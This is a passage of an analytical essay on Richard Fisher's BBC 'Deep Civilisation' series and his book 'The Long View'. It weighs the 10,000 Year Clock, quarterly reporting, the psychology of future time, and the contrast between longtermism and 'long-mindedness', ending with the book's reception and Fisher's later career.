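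A longer outlook also isn't necessarily kinder. Their examples of the legacy stance include a series on "cathedral wealth" that the bank UBS supported for investors. Krznaric praises cathedral thinking too, but he points out that Hitler wanted a Thousand Year Reich and that a former head of Goldman Sachs described the bank as "long-term greedy". He argues that long-term projects need a sense of justice between generations to guide them. So art would have to both lengthen people's horizons and widen their sympathies, and an artwork might do only one of these.

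The best support for Saltmarshe and Pembroke may come from Yahaba, Japan, where people who dressed up and played someone from 2060, a kind of theatre, agreed to a higher water bill. But they were also planning a real town with their neighbours and had to make a decision at the end. Gallery visitors usually do neither, so the Yahaba results may not apply to most of the art on the list.

### The 10,000 Year Clock

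Rose was already helping to build the Long Now Foundation's clock, which is meant to last 10,000 years, when he wrote his essay. The foundation notes that Fisher edited the essay.

Danny Hillis, who proposed the clock, designed it to run for 10,000 years with very little maintenance. It will tick once a year. Krznaric says building it is so slow because it is meant to stay accurate the whole time. Visitors will hike through the Texas desert and climb steps cut into a mountain, each representing a million years of geological time. At the top they can turn a winding mechanism and hear a chime by the musician Brian Eno. The clock can only change how people think if they keep coming to see it.

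Hillis and his colleagues began assembling the clock in 2018, inside a mountain that belongs to Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon and the project's main funder. In 2020 Krznaric expected the work to take at least another decade.

The writer David Karpf considers the project a failure of imagination. In a 2022 newsletter, he recalled that Hillis had also co-founded a company to speed up cancer research. When an interviewer asked in 2011 how he could justify working on the clock instead, Hillis replied that it was more important than cancer because it would "make more difference to more people" over the long run. Karpf, who has lost friends and loved ones to cancer, would like a cure soon. He also thinks wealthy people can admire the next ten millennia because they expect their money to protect them from the climate disasters of the next few decades. The clock stands next to Bezos's private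 spaceport, and paying members of the foundation can jump the queue for tours.

Karpf goes too far when he argues that, on the clock-builders' view, the date of a cure hardly matters because everyone it saves will be dead in 500 years anyway. Someone who counts all lives equally still counts the patients whom an earlier cure would save. It also isn't clear that the clock deprived anyone of a cure, since Hillis's company sold its assets in 2018 without producing a commercially viable treatment or test. The objection is stronger on evidence, because Hillis ranked a monument above medical research based on a benefit that nobody has measured.

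Karpf would rather give people less weight the further away they are in time. The philosopher William MacAskill had argued that if a hiker leaves broken glass on a path, it doesn't matter whether a child steps on it next week or in a century. Karpf replies that over a century many other people could have picked up the glass, so the responsibility gradually passes from the hiker to everyone. That is reasonable for litter, but it doesn't work for damage that later generations can't repair, such as the extinction of a species or the permanent loss of industry that worried Baum.

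The foundation's case for the clock is that people need to care about the future before they'll do much for it. According to Krznaric, Stewart Brand, who wrote a book about the project in 1999, wanted people to expand their time horizons and wasn't trying to predict anything. Krznaric, a research fellow of the foundation, admits that it's awkward to take money from the man behind the "Buy Now" button, and that the clock is less practical than the Svalbard seed vault in the Arctic, which protects seeds from 6,000 plant species. He defends the clock as a symbol and a place of pilgrimage, like a medieval cathedral.

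Cathedrals, though, were useful to the people who lived around them, who could worship there every week. Most people will know a clock in a remote desert only through a story or a photograph. That may inspire a few of them, as it has clearly inspired Krznaric, but a much cheaper story could do the same.

### The remaining essays

The season's other essays, on technology, forecasting, ethics, engineered nature, intelligence and evolution, dealt less with remedies for short-termism. Two essays discussed religion, first Brandon Ambrosino's and then Sumit Paul-Choudhury's in August.

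## From the series to Fisher's book The Long View

The season's last essay appeared in August 2019, and Fisher spent the following academic year at MIT. According to the university's Knight Science Journalism Program, he wanted to find out how short-termism became so widespread, and whether it is part of human nature or a recent development. The research led to his book *The Long View: Why We Need to Transform How the World Sees Time*, published in March 2023.

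### The year at MIT

Fisher gave Tsubaki his first answers in 2020. He thought evolution had equipped people well for the long term because we are capable of "mental time travel". We can recall our earliest memory, then roughly imagine our lives several decades from now. In the book he draws on the psychologist Thomas Suddendorf, who argues that this ability was vital to our evolutionary success. Neuroscience Of's *The Psychology of Connecting to Deep Time* illustrates the idea with two early humans approaching a bear's cave. One walks straight in, while the other imagines being eaten, hesitates and survives. A few animals plan ahead too, though humans seem to go much further. Scrub jays hide food for later, and a chimpanzee in a Swedish zoo stored rocks to throw at visitors.

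If people can think ahead so well, something else must keep them from doing it, and Fisher looked for the cause partly in history. He told Tsubaki that in the Middle Ages people often saw time as a cycle of seasons and rulers. The historian Lucian Hölscher calls the change that followed the "discovery of the future". For a brief period in the 1700s, European intellectuals imagined life centuries ahead, early geologists began to grasp the age of the Earth, and writers set stories in the far future. Fisher said this hadn't continued, and that people in the 21st century live under what he calls temporal stresses, the cultural and economic pressures that shorten their outlook. His examples were capitalism's focus on short-term growth and the rise of populist politics.

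The book's history is less tidy. Foster writes in *Stop All the Clocks* that, in Fisher's account, the medieval church already treated time as linear, while life outside it mostly followed the seasons. Work on Wells Cathedral lasted from about 1175 to 1490. Linear time had become normal in commerce by the 17th century, when people in Amsterdam could buy life insurance. The publisher, Headline, adds that writers in the early 20th century were still imagining worlds thousands of years away, long after the brief period that Fisher had described to Tsubaki. People seem to have gained and lost interest in the future more than once, so it is hard to blame any single invention or economic system, and Fisher himself says there is no simple answer.

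The cathedrals may also make medieval people seem more farsighted than they were, because the cathedrals are still standing while most of what those people built for their own convenience has gone.

### Quarterly reports

Fisher's best-known example of a temporal stress is the quarterly report, in which a company tells investors every three months how it is doing. In *We human beings are just flashes of sunlight on a pond*, he told Ivan (2023) that the practice goes back to the New York Stock Exchange in the 1920s and took decades to become the norm. A manager who must show good figures in three months has a reason to cut spending that will pay off in ten years. The Adam Smith Institute's *Book Review* lists research, advertising and patents among the things Fisher says suffer as a result.

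Fisher argues more broadly that targets change behaviour. When it rains in New York, taxi drivers reach their daily earnings target early and go home, just when passengers most need them. *How to do mental time travel*, Fisher's guide for the magazine Psyche, gives a worse example from the sociologist Robert Jackall. A new factory manager receives steep short-term targets and meets them by overworking the staff and the machines. The manager is promoted, and the next one inherits worn-out equipment and a workforce whose best people have left.

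But demanding bosses and quick promotion are enough to make Jackall's manager think short-term, so abolishing quarterly reports might not change much. Fisher says the data show that leaders who have to report to the market invest less for the long term, but some investors are unconvinced. In Alliance Witan's *The Big Question* (2026), the fund manager Simon Denison-Smith, responding to Donald Trump's proposal that American companies report every six months instead, said he didn't really see evidence that quarterly reporting made managers obsessively short-term at shareholders' expense. Fund managers have their own interests in this, but evidence could settle the disagreement. The best test would follow the same companies before and after a change in the rules.

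Fisher also looks to Japan, home to some of the world's oldest businesses. According to the Bailiwick Express, he said at a literary festival in Guernsey that the longer a company has existed, the longer it is likely to last. Scheffer and colleagues found the reverse for young states. A company might survive because it sells something people always need, or because it owns its land, and then become famous for its patience. Looking only at the survivors doesn't show how many equally patient companies went bankrupt.

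### Why the future seems far away

The book's other main explanation is psychological. Fisher draws on construal level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, which treats time as a kind of distance. We talk about the "far" or "distant" future, and we picture it as we picture faraway places, vaguely and in the abstract. The present seems solid and urgent by comparison. But the future will happen here, perhaps to our own grandchildren in the same street. Fisher told Ivan that he avoids the words "far" and "distant" for this reason. The habit is hard to break, though, and he uses "distant future" in his Psyche guide, as well as the spatial words "long" and "deep" in the titles of the book and the series.

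Grammar might also make the future seem more distant. In 2013 the economist Keith Chen compared languages by how they mark future time. An English speaker usually says "it will rain tomorrow", while a German speaker can say the equivalent of "tomorrow, it rains". Chen found that people whose languages allow this use of the present tense were more likely to save money and make healthy choices, perhaps because the future seems closer to them.

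German and English speakers differ in much more than grammar. A later study tried to deal with this problem in Merano, an Italian city (the interview calls it Murano) where German-speaking and Italian-speaking families live side by side in similar economic circumstances and send their children to the same schools. The German-speaking children were more likely to wait for a bigger reward. Fisher calls the evidence tentative and says other factors could explain it. He is right to be careful, because neighbours who speak different languages at home may also bring up their children differently.

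Fisher has better evidence that people can deliberately make the future feel closer. The psychologist Hal Hershfield found that people set aside more money for retirement after seeing pictures of their own faces edited to look old. In another experiment, researchers gave two groups the same facts about climate change, but one group also read about a woman in 2105 with sunburn and a rash from swimming in a polluted sea. That group was more likely to pick up environmental brochures on the way out.

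Neither experiment shows that people will give up much for strangers in 2105, because taking a brochure requires no sacrifice and saving for retirement helps the saver. But both experiments measured changes in behaviour, which Saltmarshe and Pembroke could not offer for art. The results also support Fisher's decision to write about 2100 through his daughter.

### What came from the season

The opening essay of the series already mentioned Fisher's daughter and criticised short-termism. Fisher appeared on the FUTURES Podcast in September 2023, and the summary of that episode, *The Long View w/ Richard Fisher* (2023), still called short-termism the greatest threat to civilisation. The season's title, "Deep Civilisation", also reappeared as the name of a society that Fisher hopes people will build.

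When the book was published, Fisher traced it to the MIT fellowship and his own family, and didn't mention the season. He first thought about his daughter and the year 2100 soon after her birth in 2013, years before he commissioned the essays. Josh Glancy, who reviewed the book for the Sunday Times, described it as the product of a decade's thinking. The season was probably one stage in that thinking, and editing fourteen or so essays on the subject must have given Fisher material, though how much is unclear. Tom Chatfield and David Robson, who both wrote for the season, later endorsed the book.

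### Deep civilisation as an ideal

In an extract published by Big Think, Fisher contrasts a "time-blinkered" society, which can't escape the present, with a deep civilisation, which has "a richer sense of its roots, and its trajectory into tomorrow". In a deep civilisation, he writes, businesses pursue ethical and sustainable goals, politicians support policies that benefit people and other living creatures in all times, and journalists provide context instead of outrage. Every citizen knows that they are one link in a chain of generations and that their society is unfinished, and they pass on the hope of a better one.

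Fisher's description of a deep civilisation includes much more than his definition. A society could know its history thoroughly, plan centuries ahead and still treat foreigners or the poor terribly. Krznaric made this point with the example of Hitler's Thousand Year Reich. Fisher's deep civilisation therefore needs a sense of justice as well as a sense of time. He includes justice in his description but doesn't show that a longer outlook would produce it.

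He doesn't think we are ready for such a society yet, but he points out that people have learned to live by other abstract ideas, such as law, charity and peace.

Fisher bases his case for trying on "existential hope", a term he borrows from other long-term thinkers. It means the possibility of things turning radically better, the opposite of existential catastrophe. He recommends it as an answer to doomism, which he sometimes meets when he talks about the long term and someone replies that we'll all be gone. He thinks doomism keeps people stuck in the present, too helpless or angry to act, and he would rather assume that he can do something. Most of the scholars he has met who study the end of the world aren't doomist either, and hope for a flourishing future often motivates them.

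This is a good reason to act, but a poor one for optimism. If you can't tell whether your efforts will matter, you lose more by wrongly giving up than by wrongly trying, at least when trying takes few resources. You can't infer the odds of success from that. The scholars' hopefulness is also weak evidence, since people who consider catastrophe inevitable have little reason to make a career of preventing it.

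Fisher also appeals to the "end of history" illusion. People accept that they have changed a great deal since childhood, yet expect to stay roughly as they are now. He suggests that whole societies make the same mistake and so can't imagine how much better they might become. They might equally fail to imagine how much worse they could become. The extract ends with a choice between destroying our species and flourishing for millions of years, which is starker than the four trajectories he wrote about in 2019. Baum and colleagues gave a lot of attention to survivors who neither die out nor recover.

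### From "long-termist" to "long-minded"

While he was at MIT, Fisher also wrote a newsletter, *The Long-termist's Field Guide*. It had a running glossary he called "long-terminology", which the Long Now Foundation liked for presenting Oxford's longtermism as just one of several meanings of "long". Fisher later renamed the newsletter *The Long View: A Field Guide* and replaced "long-termist" with "long-minded".

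Andrew Curry, who works in futures research, explained in Resilience's *A lexicon of time* (2023) that the old word no longer suited Fisher because it had become so closely associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Fisher uses "long-mindedness" to mean learning from history and staying aware of how our actions affect the future. He pairs it with "present-mindedness", giving the moment our full attention when it deserves it, in an emergency or to enjoy life.

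That same spring, Fisher set out the disagreement in an essay for Vox. He wrote that longtermism seems to set present needs against future ones, and that its critics think it would put more than 100 trillion hypothetical people ahead of the 8 billion alive today. He had found other ways of caring about future generations that "needn't mean prioritizing the future above all". Shinto worshippers, for example, have been rebuilding their grand shrine for over 1,300 years. In the German town of Wemding, residents meet once a decade to add a block to a pyramid they plan to finish in 3183. Members of the Long Now Foundation's London group help maintain the White Horse of Uffington, a figure cut into a chalk hillside about 3,000 years ago.

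These traditions have an advantage over the 10,000 Year Clock, which Hillis designed to need very little maintenance, because their upkeep gives each generation a job to do and a reason to teach the next one. But participants give up very little. Someone can enjoy a Saturday chalking a horse without ever having to choose between their own interests and those of future people.

Fisher also believes that a longer view makes the present more meaningful, and he gives an example from his own life. While he was writing the book, his son was stillborn. He told Ivan that this was a time to be present for his family, and that thinking about the long term didn't seem likely to help. Yet in the operating theatre he and his wife talked about happy memories and hoped for a better time ahead. He says he isn't an expert on mental health and can speak only from experience.

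### The longtermist reply

A longtermist could accept most of this. MacAskill uses the weaker form of the view, in which the long-run future is "a key moral priority" and there is room for others, including poverty today. He also uses an image close to Fisher's chain of generations, calling us "the ancients" because we may be living at the beginning of history. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on parts of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, had already urged longtermists to think of civilisation as a project shared between generations, and Fisher quoted him in the Vox essay.

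The person who shared Fisher's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, called long-mindedness a more pluralist version of longtermism and was glad to see an article about its broad appeal. Nobody commented, so the post reflects only one reader's opinion.

Critics mainly dispute the strong form of longtermism, which MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves defend. It holds that consequences thousands of years away can outweigh our other moral reasons. Dylan Matthews discusses this view in *The case for caring about the year 3000*. Critics reply that we have duties to our families and political communities that don't depend on adding up consequences. Matthews gives to global poverty charities because he is much more confident that we know how to prevent malaria deaths than how to keep humanity going for another thousand years. But he admits that Greaves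 and MacAskill make a strong case for putting more of his time and money into humanity's long-term survival.

Fisher's "needn't" doesn't settle this. A person can care about grandparents, neighbours and people in the year 3000 at once, but a government can't spend the same billion pounds on both hospitals and preventing a pandemic in 2090. He knew this in 2020, when he told his MIT profiler that we haven't worked out "how much sacrifice we are willing to bear" for future generations. Longtermists have at least proposed a way to work it out, though many people dislike the results.

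His own starting point is relationships. He argues that people in the future stop being strangers once we see them as part of a chain that includes our parents and children. This is more appealing than a calculation, but the connection weakens with distance, so it gives a strong reason to care about 2100 and a fairly weak one to care about the year 100,000. In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Riedener defends something like this result. He argues that caring as much about people in the far future as about our contemporaries would make our lives less authentic and less meaningful. His argument would undermine the strongest versions of longtermism, though he still finds it plausible that we should do much more for the far future than we do now.

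Fisher doesn't keep strictly to relationships, either. In Guernsey he used the longtermists' argument from numbers, telling his audience that trillions of people will live if humanity survives another million years, and that this adds to our responsibility. In practice the two sides may differ less over what to do than over how to talk about it. Fisher says the greatest legacy he can hope to leave is a world in which later generations can choose their own future, because he can't know what they will want. Extinction would take away that choice, so he and MacAskill both have reason to make preventing it a priority.

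### Reviews, an award and Aeon

The reviews were mostly warm. Foster called *The Long View* "a war book", about a struggle for a view of time that gives us a chance of survival. The economist Tyler Cowen found it "sprawling in its coverage, but clear throughout", which is about as critical as the quotations on Fisher's website get, though authors usually leave out their worst reviews. Clover (2023) reviewed it for the Intergenerational Justice Review together with Krznaric's *The Good Ancestor*, which covers much of the same ground.

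In *The good ancestor*, a review for the New Zealand Listener that the NZ Herald also carried, Meduna (2023) praised Fisher's storytelling and said stories carry the entire book. She criticised longtermism, which opponents consider too detached from present suffering. She singled out its techno-utopian branch, associated with Elon Musk and other Silicon Valley billionaires, and the fear that it could lead to an elitist future dominated by AI. She thought Fisher was well aware of the tension. Despite Fisher's new vocabulary, even sympathetic reviewers kept using the old word. Meduna described longtermism as the book's focus, and Foster wrote that Fisher wanted a shift to "long-termism".

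The Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, recommended the book too, although Fisher puts a good deal of the blame for short-termism on capitalism. Its reviewer used Fisher's argument to support building laboratories on parts of the green belt, the protected land around English cities, because new medicines would benefit future generations. A conservationist could use the same book to defend the green belt for those generations, so getting both of them to think about 2100 doesn't settle which one is right.

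In 2023 the Association of Professional Futurists named *The Long View* one of its 14 top winners, from 106 submissions. Another winner was the Welsh future generations commissioner's review of the Welsh Government. The judges already take the future seriously, so the award is better evidence of Fisher's standing among such people than of his influence on anyone else.

Fisher has since left the BBC, though he still writes for it and has made short films for it, including a trilogy about deep time. The newsletter has had 27 issues, including one on "the seven dangers of long-term thinking", but none for about two years, according to Reletter's *The Long View*. He is now an honorary professor at University College London, where he teaches science journalism, and a senior editor at the magazine Aeon. Aeon's *Richard Fisher* page lists essays he has edited on some of the season's subjects, including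 one by Luke Kemp on how collapse often benefited ordinary people and another on whether we should use genetic technology to save species, a question close to Lauren Holt's.

In an April 2026 interview with Neuroscience Of, Fisher worried that AI and the general acceleration of culture could gradually weaken our ability to think deeply, like an unused muscle.
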